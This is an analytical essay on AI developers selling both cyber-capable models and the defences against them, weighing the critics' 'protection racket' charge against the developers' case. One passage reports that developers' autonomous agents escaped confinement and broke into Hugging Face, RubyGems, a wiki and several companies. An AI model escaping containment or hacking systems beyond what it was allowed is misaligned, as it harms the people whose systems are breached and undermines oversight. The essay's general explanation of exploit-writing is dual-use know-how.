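# When AI developers sell both dangerous capabilities and the defences against them

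## What AI developers sell to defenders, and on what terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their newest models can find flaws in software and work out how to break in through them. During 2026 these companies built a business selling models, tools and privileged access to organisations that want to repair their own flaws before an intruder finds them. Critics see a conflict of interest, because the developers' financial stake could bias judgements that others rely on, whether or not it does. The developers reply that defenders need the strongest models early. Most of the products and evidence concern cybersecurity, but there are smaller cases in biology and proof of identity.

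### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. Suppose a program copies each incoming message into a space in memory with room for 64 characters, without checking the message's length. A 500-character message then spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program may keep the address of the instruction it will run next.

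To find such a flaw, a person or a model reads the code (or, if the source code is secret, takes apart the finished program), guesses where a check is missing, writes an input that should trigger the flaw, and runs it to see whether the program crashes. Attacker and defender do the same work up to this point. An attacker then chooses the overflowing characters so that the program jumps to the attacker's own instructions, and finds a way past the protections in modern operating systems, which often takes a second vulnerability. The result is an exploit, a working way to abuse the flaw. A defender adds the missing length check, confirms that the same input no longer crashes the program, makes sure the rest of the program still works, and sends users the repair, which is called a patch.

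In practice the two paths overlap. Maintainers with a hundred bug reports want to know which ones matter, and a working exploit is the most convincing evidence that a bug does. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, routinely write exploits. A model that refused to write any exploit would be less useful to both groups. An ability like this, which serves both attackers and defenders, is called a dual-use capability.

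Timing also matters, because a patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it, and it reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program. *Anthropic-IPO* (Althaus, 2026), a fund manager's commentary on cybersecurity shares, recalls a 2025 experiment in which two researchers' system turned publicly documented vulnerabilities into working exploits in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. The researchers had selected the vulnerabilities and worked in a test environment, so harder targets may well take longer. Even so, a software maker has good reason to pay for a head start of just a few weeks.

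### Safeguards, gated access and defensive products

Developers and journalists use "defence" for several quite different things, and arguments about this business go wrong when people slide between them.

A safeguard is a measure built around a model to stop the developer's own customers from misusing it to harm the public, such as a filter that blocks requests to attack somebody's server. A defensive product is a tool or service that protects the buyer's own systems, such as a scanner that checks a bank's code every night and proposes patches. Gated access means supplying a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to customers the developer has vetted.

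Gated access is awkward because it is both a safety measure and a sales channel. When Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026, it told investors that it had designed strict guardrails and trusted access programmes to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, outlined a business plan in which OpenAI builds high-quality models specialised in security, supplies them to vetted customers, and then teaches those customers to use them. He added that OpenAI could not sell powerful security products indiscriminately. IT之家's *OpenAI 眼中的新 AI 金矿* relayed his remarks in November from the technology publication The Information.

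A developer can vet customers and profit from them without contradiction, just as a pharmacy checks prescriptions and makes money. But part of what an approved customer gets is the removal of an obstacle that the seller put there. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, for instance, quotes a description of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber as "less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks". The developer's choice of what the general version refuses therefore affects how much the special version is worth.

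### Anthropic: Glasswing, Mythos and Claude Security

Anthropic entered the market on 20 February 2026 with a tool that searches code for vulnerabilities by itself. Investors saw it as a competitor to the security industry. By the close of trading, Althaus notes, shares of Okta and SailPoint had each lost more than 9% and those of CrowdStrike about 8%. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the founding partners, and that day their shares rose by 6.2% and 4.9%. Share prices move for many reasons, and Althaus thinks both reactions were overdone. But the contrast fits the terms of the two offers, since a scanner that Anthropic sells directly can replace a security company's product, while a model that Anthropic supplies to the company can improve it.

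Glasswing is a programme that gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, at the time Anthropic's most capable model, which the company kept off general sale. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the arrangement a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models until then. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

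The defensive label does little to narrow the skills that partners may use the model for. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough* lists the permitted work as finding vulnerabilities in local code, testing finished programs without seeing their source code, protecting laptops and servers, and penetration testing. An intruder would want a model for all of these jobs except protecting laptops and servers. The work is defensive because the partner owns the target or has permission to test it.

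Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. Outlook Business reported that once the preview ends, Anthropic expects to charge standard prices per token (the fragment of text by which developers bill), both through its own interface and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The arrangement resembles a free trial, but it had real value for the partners because Anthropic was not selling the model to the general public.

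On 2 June 2026 Anthropic widened Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Miami Herald, although accounts differ on whether that number includes the first cohort. The newcomers run power grids, water systems, hospitals and communications networks, or make hardware that others depend on. They reportedly include Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic chose many of them because they maintain code that other organisations rely on. A patch to a widely used component reaches everyone who installs the update. Anthropic estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

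Also in June, Anthropic began offering its strongest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with tighter safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to approved users with looser ones. A single system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) covered both. On its page for security customers, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, the company said it was working towards a trusted access programme that would steadily open Mythos 5 to more users. On the same page, it offered all security teams open-source reference tools and Claude Security, a product for finding and fixing flaws in a customer's own code, which companies could buy without the approval required for Mythos 5.

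These terms changed under pressure from buyers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by early September Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Fable and Mythos because customers had complained about how often the models refused. Anthropic had also required business customers to let it store their data so that it could watch for misuse, but it now introduced a way to monitor without storage. OpenAI had recently previewed something very similar. The storage rule may have reduced Anthropic's sales. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), lists Fable's data-retention terms among several reasons for a comparatively weak third quarter. These changes show that customers bargain over safeguards much as they do over other contract terms, but not whether the original safeguards were too strict or the later ones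 too loose.

### OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported in May that OpenAI had announced its restricted-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Anthropic launched Glasswing, and had since opened it to thousands of individuals and organisations. OpenAI checks users' identities under know-your-customer rules like those banks apply. Anthropic began with a few dozen chosen institutions, whereas OpenAI let individual practitioners apply and sorted them by how much they could prove about themselves.

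The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI divides it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and restricts both to authorised defensive work. Blue gives partners access to general-purpose frontier models. Engadget reported that in August these included GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Red is open only on application, and OpenAI has used it to try out its newest specialised model. Both tiers remain subject to the company's usage policies and other controls. OpenAI says it aims to spare legitimate users "unnecessary friction" by making the safeguards more precise.

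OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, a specialised model for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing large bodies of code and reconstructing how a finished program works. GPT-5.5-Cyber was available by May and GPT-5.6-Cyber by August. Reuters' *OpenAI set to preview cybersecurity-focused GPT-6 AI model within days* (2026) relayed a Fortune report, based on unnamed sources, that in late September a limited group of Daybreak Red customers was already testing GPT-6 Cyber, the fourth such model of the year. The same sources expected a new product to help customers deploy the model more safely and with less manual work.

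OpenAI also sells through other companies. Under the process OpenAI sets out for applicants, a security firm applies to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, discusses its plans with OpenAI, builds and tests a service with help from OpenAI's engineers, and then embeds the model in what it sells. The firm's customers benefit from the model, but only the partner has direct access to it, as ITPro explained in June, so OpenAI has to vet one security company rather than each of that company's thousands of clients. The programme expanded in August to include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, although Cyber Daily's *OpenAI launches Project Glasswing rival, Daybreak* (2026) presented it as new in the middle of that month.

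Companies on the partner list may have committed to very little. Akamai, which runs a large share of the internet's content delivery, said in its endorsement that it looked forward to evaluating how it might use the technology. CrowdStrike went further in September, when it announced that it would bring GPT-5.6-Cyber into Falcon, its main security platform, and help secure OpenAI's Codex agents, which are programs that write and run code with little supervision. CrowdStrike and Cisco also belong to Glasswing, so the large security vendors are evidently buying from both developers.

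Daybreak had no public price list when The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* described it in May. Interested organisations could request a vulnerability scan or contact the sales team. OpenAI also set up Patch the Planet with the security consultancy Trail of Bits to help open-source projects, whose maintainers are often unpaid, fix reported flaws. More than 30 projects had signed up by June, including the programming languages Python and Go and the file-transfer tool cURL, according to ITPro.

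IT之家 reported that by late November OpenAI's programme had reached thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. It also said outsiders still could not tell how OpenAI would turn this into a product that sells profitably at scale.

### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft had large security businesses before their models could find serious flaws. Google bought the incident-response firm Mandiant in 2022 and agreed in 2025 to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which secures companies' cloud systems. Google's researchers have built AI agents that look for vulnerabilities and write patches. Microsoft told investors in January 2023 that its security revenue had passed $20 billion over twelve months, and since 2024 it has sold Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff.

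Both companies also have several roles in the newer market. They are launch partners in Glasswing, they plan to resell Mythos through their clouds, and their own operating systems and browsers are among the software that most needs checking. When a flaw turns up in Windows or Chrome, the company that sells the protection also has to repair the product, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell protection for other people's code.

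### Biology and proof of identity

The pattern exists outside cybersecurity on a smaller scale. A model that can help design a vaccine may also help somebody design a pathogen, and OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was working out rules for giving vetted institutions access to more helpful biology models, for purposes such as diagnostics and medical countermeasures. Later that year it invested in two biodefence start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio. Identity verification fits the pattern less closely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin), which scans people's irises to certify that an account belongs to a unique human. This certification becomes more valuable as AI models get better at passing for people. But Tools for Humanity is separate from OpenAI, and their financial link is through Altman, so a rule about what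 OpenAI may sell would not apply to World.

### Credits and cash

Headlines about subsidies tend to add cash and usage credits together. Cash can pay for a maintainer's salary, a rival's tool or an outside auditor, while usage credits buy only the seller's own product and cost the seller less than their face value.

The credits' actual cost to Anthropic is not public, but the company's accounts allow a rough guess. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If that ratio held for Mythos Preview, $100 million in credits would cost Anthropic about $55 million to honour. The true figure could be well below that, because the computing bill also includes training new models, or above it if Mythos is unusually expensive to run. Anthropic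 also committed only "up to" $100 million, so it will bear the full cost only if the partners use all the credits.

These sums are small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the quarter that ended in June 2026, so the whole credit offer is less than 1% of one quarter's revenue. The $4 million in cash is 4% of the value of the credits.

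OpenAI's support is similar. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company's Cybersecurity Grant Program reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 research projects in its first two years. OpenAI then added "microgrants" of credits for its own models. Nexairi's *What is GPT-5.4-Cyber and why did OpenAI build it?* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI offered a further $10 million in credits through Trusted Access for Cyber. Credits help small open-source projects, which could hardly afford to run a frontier model over their entire code. But they also accustom software maintainers to one supplier's tools, and projects must still find staff to check the results and write the patches.

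### What the companies think the business is worth

OpenAI's leaders have been the most openly optimistic. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told Bloomberg Television at a Dublin summit on 14 October 2026 that she expected cybersecurity to be "a big driver of our business", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. She gave no revenue forecast. At the same event she urged AI companies to sell "solutions" rather than "fear", and spoke of finding flaws in old code and patching them at "machine speed", according to The Irish Times' *AI firms should ‘sell solutions’ rather than ‘fear’* (2026).

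In November Friar went further, suggesting that outside estimates of the cybersecurity market, at more than $300 billion, might understate its long-term potential. Brockman suggested that security could become a bigger opportunity than coding. IT之家 reported both remarks, citing The Information. The Irish Times noted that recent reports put OpenAI's total annualised revenue at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than earlier reports had. A tenth of a $300 billion market would be $30 billion, more than half of that revenue. That would be attractive to a company that has yet to make a profit, but nobody has shown that OpenAI can win such a share.

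Analysts disagree about whether the money would come from new spending or existing budgets. Meta Marshall of Morgan Stanley estimated in September that AI agents could help to more than double the market for identity security, to $60 billion within two years, because companies will have to control what those agents can access. The investment firm Wedbush saw customers shifting their existing security budgets towards broader platforms without spending more overall. (Asianet Newsable cites both.) If Wedbush is right, frontier developers' revenue from defence would come entirely at the expense of older security companies, which would give those companies a strong reason to become partners.

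Anthropic has had to publish far more about its finances because it sold shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares in November at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Tribune and The Indian Express reported total revenue and customer numbers by spending from the filing, including more than 11,900 customers who had paid at least $100,000 over twelve months. Neither newspaper gave a separate figure for security. Friar's reported remarks don't include a figure for OpenAI's security sales either. Microsoft did disclose a figure of $20 billion, but it dates from early 2023 and covers conventional security software.

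So nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can say how much either company earns from defence. Any estimate would also have to define which spending counts as defence. A bank that pays for Claude by the token may use it one day to write a payment system and the next to search that system for flaws, and both uses appear on the same bill.

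## The charge that developers profit from a danger they create

### The critics' words

The best-known version of the charge came from a competitor, Sam Altman. In April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that it was "clearly incredible marketing" to reserve Mythos for a few organisations while warning everybody about it. He paraphrased the sales pitch as "we have built a bomb, we were about to drop it on your head", followed by an offer to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported the remarks on 22 April.

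Altman was badly placed to make this accusation, because OpenAI had released its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week earlier. The $100 million price he gave was also odd, since that was the value of the usage credits Anthropic had promised to give its partners. He also has a long record of raising alarms himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI model to sell then, so people in this business evidently voice fear for reasons other than marketing, and this weakens his accusation.

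Commentators soon extended the jibe to the whole industry. In a September 2026 editorial, the Indian business daily Mint suspected developers of a "create-a-gap-and-fill-it" business model, in which they expose infrastructure operators to attack and then offer them subsidised help. The subsidies had grown by then. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, with a $1 billion pledge to widen access to defensive tools and training. Mint welcomed the help but advised readers to be wary of "relying on shields from those making what they're needed for".

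Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and venture capital, was more resigned that month, arguing that customers might dislike "buying solutions from the people who caused the problem" but might not have much choice. Erik Bernhardsson, whose company Modal runs AI infrastructure, said that frontier models had partly replaced the expensive security consultants he used to hire. So at least some buyers think the defences are worth having.

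In late August, more than a hundred organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter urging companies, security vendors and governments to strengthen their defences while there was time. The Blaze (2026), a conservative American outlet, complained about who would pay for this. Its reporter read the letter as a request that others clean up a mess the AI companies had made. Jon Stokes, an AI entrepreneur the reporter consulted, thought developers should supply their best models to government agencies and a few vetted groups at cost, and probably below it.

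The American senator Ron Wyden made a similar charge about ordinary software before any of these products existed. On 10 September 2025 he asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft for negligence. Wyden (2025) wrote that Microsoft had become "like an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims", because it shipped insecure software and ran a multibillion-dollar side business in security add-ons.

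The argument starts with a developer choosing to build a model that makes it cheaper to break into computers. Everyone who runs a computer then needs better protection, including people who never wanted the model. The developer knows more than anybody else about the new danger and sells one of the best tools against it. It earns money from both the model and the protection, while most of the losses fall on people who had no part in either sale. The argument does not require anybody at the company to want an attack.

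### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

Developers can no longer answer that criminals break into computers and AI companies do not, because in 2026 the companies' own systems did so. Asianet Newsable's *NET, ZS, PANW End Second Week Higher* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that one of its autonomous agents had escaped confinement and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mint's editorial adds that OpenAI's AI hacked a German wiki and made 15,000 edits there, and that Anthropic's Claude agents breached three companies during test runs. Headlines in Infosecurity Magazine on 10 and 14 September report a further incident at Anthropic and a break-in by a swarm of OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called such incidents "early warning shots", according to Asianet Newsable's *Cybersecurity Stocks Retreat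 From Record Highs*. In these cases the developers produced the danger themselves, without any customer misusing their products. But nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone at the companies intended the break-ins or profited from them, and a handful of incidents is weak evidence of how much of the general threat comes from frontier models.

### Whether a developer is a racketeer

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European states grew much as organised crime does, by selling protection against dangers they had partly caused. He defined a racketeer as someone who "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". A legitimate protector sells a shield that people need but "has little control over the danger's appearance", and ideally charges no more than competitors do.

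The definition does not mention intention, and Tilly did not require it when he applied the idea to governments. He wrote that a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or are consequences of its own activities. Read literally, the definition fits a developer whose models make attacks easier and who sells defences against them, even if everyone at the company would prefer a world without attackers.

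Read literally, Tilly's definition also fits many respectable businesses. Carmakers contribute to the danger of crashes and charge extra for better brakes, and drug companies sell pills for the side effects of other pills. A racket is wicked because the racketeer himself threatens the damage he is paid to avert. Tilly's definition leaves this out, but it is present in his opening example, in which a local strong man threatens a shopkeeper and holds off if he is paid. OpenAI does not punish hospitals that buy nothing from it, and a hospital that buys everything it sells still faces the same criminals.

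Developers do have foresight, though, as Anthropic's reported fears about Mythos Preview showed. A company that foresees a danger, proceeds anyway and sells protection stands somewhere between the strong man and the innocent protector. Tilly's remark about control suggests that its position depends on how much control it had over the danger. A developer decides whether to sell its own model, but has almost no say over what rivals release. It had very little control if a rival would have released an equally capable model a few weeks later, but a lot if it was two years ahead. It can hardly claim that it had no control over the break-ins by its own agents.

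Tilly also borrowed a way of measuring the profit from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince can hold off his enemies and keep order for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes, Lane called the extra 25 million tribute. If one of the prince's merchants pays 10 pounds for protection that costs his foreign competitors 15, the merchant gains a "protection rent" of 5 pounds. By this measure, a developer that hands out free credits collects no tribute on them, while the partners who got Mythos early earned a protection rent over competitors who had to wait. The developer could collect tribute later, once partners pay standard prices. Mint's editorial raised this concern, because customers who build their defences around one developer's tools will find it expensive to leave.

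### Four temptations

Critics usually conflate four temptations that call for different evidence. A developer might create a danger to sell protection against it, exaggerate an existing danger, charge for protection it could have built in, or overstate how well a defence works.

The accusation that developers create the danger is the most serious and the least supported. None of the critics quoted above offers evidence that security revenue has ever influenced a decision to train or release a model.

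Overstating the danger is easier, because it doesn't require building a model and a developer's statements can move markets. Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA Stocks Have Doubled This Year* (2026) summarises an analysis by IO Fund, an investment research firm, of why security shares had risen so much. The analysis cited a remark that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made at Stanford: "I no longer think we're gonna be able to just patch all the bugs". He may well be right, but he was describing a problem to which OpenAI sells a partial solution, and investors took his remark as a reason to expect more spending.

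Wyden's letter is mainly about protection that a seller could have built in. His example is the 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a large non-profit hospital network, in which hackers stole sensitive data on 5.6 million patients. A contractor clicked on a malicious link, and from that laptop the hackers gained access to administrators' accounts. Wyden wrote that this was possible because Windows still accepted by default an encryption method from the 1980s that experts had called dangerous for more than a decade. Windows supported a far better method but did not require it. In October 2024 Microsoft promised an update, which it had still not released eleven months later. This is a senator's accusation, not a regulator's finding. It also describes negligence, whereas an arsonist starts fires on purpose, so a closer comparison would be a landlord who neglects the wiring and sells fire extinguishers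 to tenants who can afford them.

AI developers face a similar temptation when they sell both the model that writes a company's code and the tool that checks it. A company that has Claude write its software and then buys Claude Security may pay once for a flaw and again to find it. Anthropic could run the check every time Claude writes code. But a thorough check uses a lot of computing time, whereas Wyden complained about a default setting, so charging separately for the check doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is withholding something it could provide cheaply. Paying twice in this way may also be uncommon for now. One founder told Newcomer that many of the flaws these tools repair come from older systems that people wrote.

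### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Overstating the danger or the defence is profitable only if buyers can't check the claims. Economists distinguish goods that people can judge before they buy, such as a shirt, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind, the credence good, whose necessity or quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Repairs were their typical example, because a driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

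Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways an expert can exploit such a customer. The expert can overtreat, by selling an expensive repair when a cheap one is enough; undertreat, by selling a cheap repair when the expensive one is needed; or overcharge, by doing the cheap repair the customer needs and billing for the expensive one. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were, and an American government survey that judged more than half of car repairs unnecessary. These figures are decades old and come from other trades, but they suggest that experts exploit customers' ignorance even in professions with strong norms against it.

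A small firm that has heard an exaggerated account of the danger may buy nightly scans by a frontier model when it only needed to install its ordinary patches on time, which is overtreatment. A firm that believes an exaggerated account of the defence suffers undertreatment, which is harder to detect in security than in car repair. A driver notices when the car still won't start, but a company that got through the year without a break-in can't tell whether its defences worked or nobody tried to break in.

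Customers can check some of what developers sell. When a model reports a flaw together with an input that crashes the program, the customer can run the input, install the patch and confirm that the crash no longer happens. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car, and the crashing input serves the same purpose. But the customer still doesn't know how many flaws the model missed or whether any attacker would have found this one.

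Whether competition can keep experts honest depends on the details. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that it can if three conditions hold:

- customers are alike;
- whoever makes the diagnosis practically has to do the repair as well;
- customers can verify which treatment they got, or the law makes the expert liable for an inadequate one.

The market for security meets these conditions poorly. A bank and a village school need very different things, and either can have one supplier find its flaws and another repair them. Sellers also accept little liability. *Cyber warranties* analysed 15 guarantees for security products and found that they transfer little risk away from the buyer, though they force vendors to be open about their products' limits. Later theory is more pessimistic. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled customers who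 differ in patience and in the cost of shopping around, and found no equilibrium free of fraud.

This problem predates AI. The *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Research Report V1.0* (2020) blamed the poor performance of conventional security products more on economics than on technology. It argued that vendors had reason to sell inferior products because buyers could not evaluate them. Unlike those vendors, an AI developer also controls much of the evidence about the danger, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

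Grigg (2008) offered a rival view in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, arguing that sellers of security, like buyers, don't know enough about how well the products work. Performance is hard to test against attackers who adapt. If Grigg is right, a developer can exaggerate a danger or a defence in good faith. A buyer would still gain little from finding an honest seller, because that seller would be guessing too.

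### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far the developer's gain depends on who pays for the damage. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the release of a model raises the world's yearly spending on security by S and, in spite of that spending, leaves extra yearly losses L from attacks. The developer wins a share a of the new spending and keeps a fraction m of its sales as profit. It also bears a fraction k of the losses, its liability share. Its yearly gain on the security side is then

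a·m·S − k·L

Suppose buyers spend $2 billion on protection (S), the developer makes 25% of those sales (a), and its profit margin is 40% (m). It sells $500 million of protection and makes a $200 million profit. If the damage is $10 billion (L) and the developer pays 1% of it (k), it pays $100 million and comes out $100 million ahead, while other people bear the remaining $9.9 billion. The developer's gain falls to zero when k reaches a·m·S divided by L, which is 2%.

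| Case | S | L | Gain when k is 1% | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $2bn | $10bn | $100m | 2% |
| Rivals would have caused 90% of both anyway | $0.2bn | $1bn | $10m | 2% |
| Better defences reduce the losses | $2bn | $4bn | $160m | 5% |

If rivals' models would have brought nine-tenths of the spending and nine-tenths of the losses anyway, this developer's release accounts for only a tenth of each. The temptation shrinks accordingly, but the liability share needed to cancel it stays the same, because the profit and the damage shrink in proportion. In reality, they may not. If the developer's launch was so widely publicised that it accounted for half of the new spending but only a tenth of the losses, the break-even liability share would be 10%.

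Better defences raise the break-even share because they reduce losses while sales stay the same, so the developer has to bear a larger fraction of those losses before its profit is gone. A developer with a small liability share also saves little by preventing other people's losses. At a share of 1%, preventing $1 billion of damage saves it $10 million, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend more than $10 million to prevent that damage. A better product might win more customers, but only if they can tell that it is better.

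If a developer doubled the new spending by exaggerating the danger, without changing the model, its gain would rise from $100 million to $300 million. Liability for attacks would not discourage this, because the exaggeration adds nothing to the losses from attacks. Fear for its reputation might discourage it. After a notorious break-in, that fear would also have the same effect as a higher k. The formula omits both effects.

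### New money or moved money

Surveys of security budgets give some idea of S. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects the market for securing AI to grow by 68.7% to almost $4.8 billion in 2027. That increase of about $2 billion in a single year makes the S in the example plausible, although the forecast covers tools for securing companies' AI systems, not everything they buy against AI-driven attacks.

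Total cybersecurity budgets have not surged. The advisory firm IANS interviewed 500 American security executives for a report it published in September 2026. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 69% named AI as a use for new money, by far the most popular choice. But 55% had kept their budgets flat or cut them. Overall, budgets in the same survey grew by 5% (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*), compared with 4% the year before and 8% in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025, *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*). The median was flat, so a minority of companies must account for most of the growth. Two other studies of 2026 budgets found similarly modest growth. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) also found an average of 5%, and Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands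 within flat budgets* describes a benchmark from the industry group RH-ISAC in which spending rises in small steps.

Within these budgets, however, companies are moving a good deal of money. IANS found that software's share of the security budget had risen from 29% to 35% in a year. For a company with a fixed budget of $10 million, that would give software sellers an extra $600,000. Large companies have sharply raised their planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities, according to The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*. Newcomer, citing the same publication, reports that companies are taking the money from older software sold by firms such as Cisco and SentinelOne, and that the announcement of Mythos started the rush. Citrini Research, whose analysis Asianet Newsable summarised in August, saw margins narrow at traditional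 makers of vulnerability scanners because language models can do the same code audits, while makers of network hardware did well. AI developers may compete further with the older firms. Security shares came under pressure in October after reports that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, its partner in Patch the Planet.

Some surveys do point to larger budgets. More than 80% of about 300 security leaders told the consultancy BCG that they were still increasing theirs into 2027. According to the IO Fund analysis, IBM found that 85% of organisations planned to spend more after learning what frontier models could do, compared with 64% in 2025. But BCG and IBM both sell services to the executives they survey, and planned increases may not be approved. Timing may explain as much of the disagreement as bias does, because many companies will have set their 2026 budgets before Anthropic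 announced Mythos in April. Analysts at Citi and Wells Fargo thought in October that security spending was picking up. Budgets for 2027 will be a better test. So far there is stronger evidence that the threat moves money between suppliers than that it increases total spending.

If total security spending stays flat, critics can't say that the security industry as a whole is profiting from fear of AI, but they can still say it of the developers. A dollar that a customer moves from an old scanner to Claude Security is worth as much to Anthropic as a dollar of new spending, so S for a developer should include the spending that a release diverts from other vendors.

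### How small the security business is

The main weakness of the charge is that developers earn so much from other products. In September 2026 Newcomer put OpenAI's annual revenue run rate above $40 billion and Anthropic's reportedly above $65 billion. It attributed the growth largely to coding agents and thought it unclear what security might add. The $500 million of security sales in the worked example would be 1.25% of OpenAI's total and less than 0.8% of Anthropic's. A model that programs well enough to generate this revenue will also be good at finding flaws, whether or not anyone sells that skill separately. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge also weakens the charge, because its face value equals five years of the security profit in the example, although any part given as credits will cost OpenAI less.

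Suppose, again for illustration, that the same release also brings in $10 billion a year from general sales at the same 40% margin. The developer now makes $4.2 billion before paying for any damage, and it would have to bear 42% of the $10 billion in losses before the release became unprofitable. Without the security business, the figure would be 40%. With numbers like these, the security business hardly affects the decision to release a dangerous model.

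The proportions may change. Newcomer reported signs that coding alone might not sustain the growth both companies wanted before going public. Uber, for example, had cut its cost per thousand model requests by almost 34% from the peak. Security could fill part of the gap, though perhaps not for long if customers mostly need help with old flaws and stop paying once they have fixed them.

A security business too small to justify training a frontier model can also influence smaller decisions, such as how alarming an announcement should be, which tasks the general version refuses, and whether a security check is free or a paid extra. A sales team could get its way on any of these without changing the company's revenue by even 1%. Newcomer imagined tense conversations inside both companies between the safety-conscious and the financially ambitious, and remarked that cybersecurity is something they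 can agree on. If so, neither group has much reason to question the company's claims about it.

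## The developers' case for selling both

Anthropic and OpenAI defend this business with a four-step argument. Skill at breaking into software comes with general skill at writing it, so a developer can't build one without the other. Rivals will soon have equally capable models. Defenders who get such a model first can repair their software before attackers catch up. Sales also pay for the safeguards and for free access for poorer defenders.

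All four are factual claims that evidence could refute. The conclusion that a developer may build such a model and profit from the defence also depends on two moral premises, that a company may create a danger if somebody else would have created it anyway, and that it may make money from people who need protection against that danger.

### A skill that comes with coding

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. They said the skill had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. This is plausible, because adding a missing length check and exploiting its absence both require working out what the program will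 do without it.

But Anthropic briefly had a model that was good at finding serious flaws and almost useless for exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, the flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser. It turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's outer layers of protection, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer on their own. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that skill at developing exploits, more than skill at finding flaws, had worried them most in testing.

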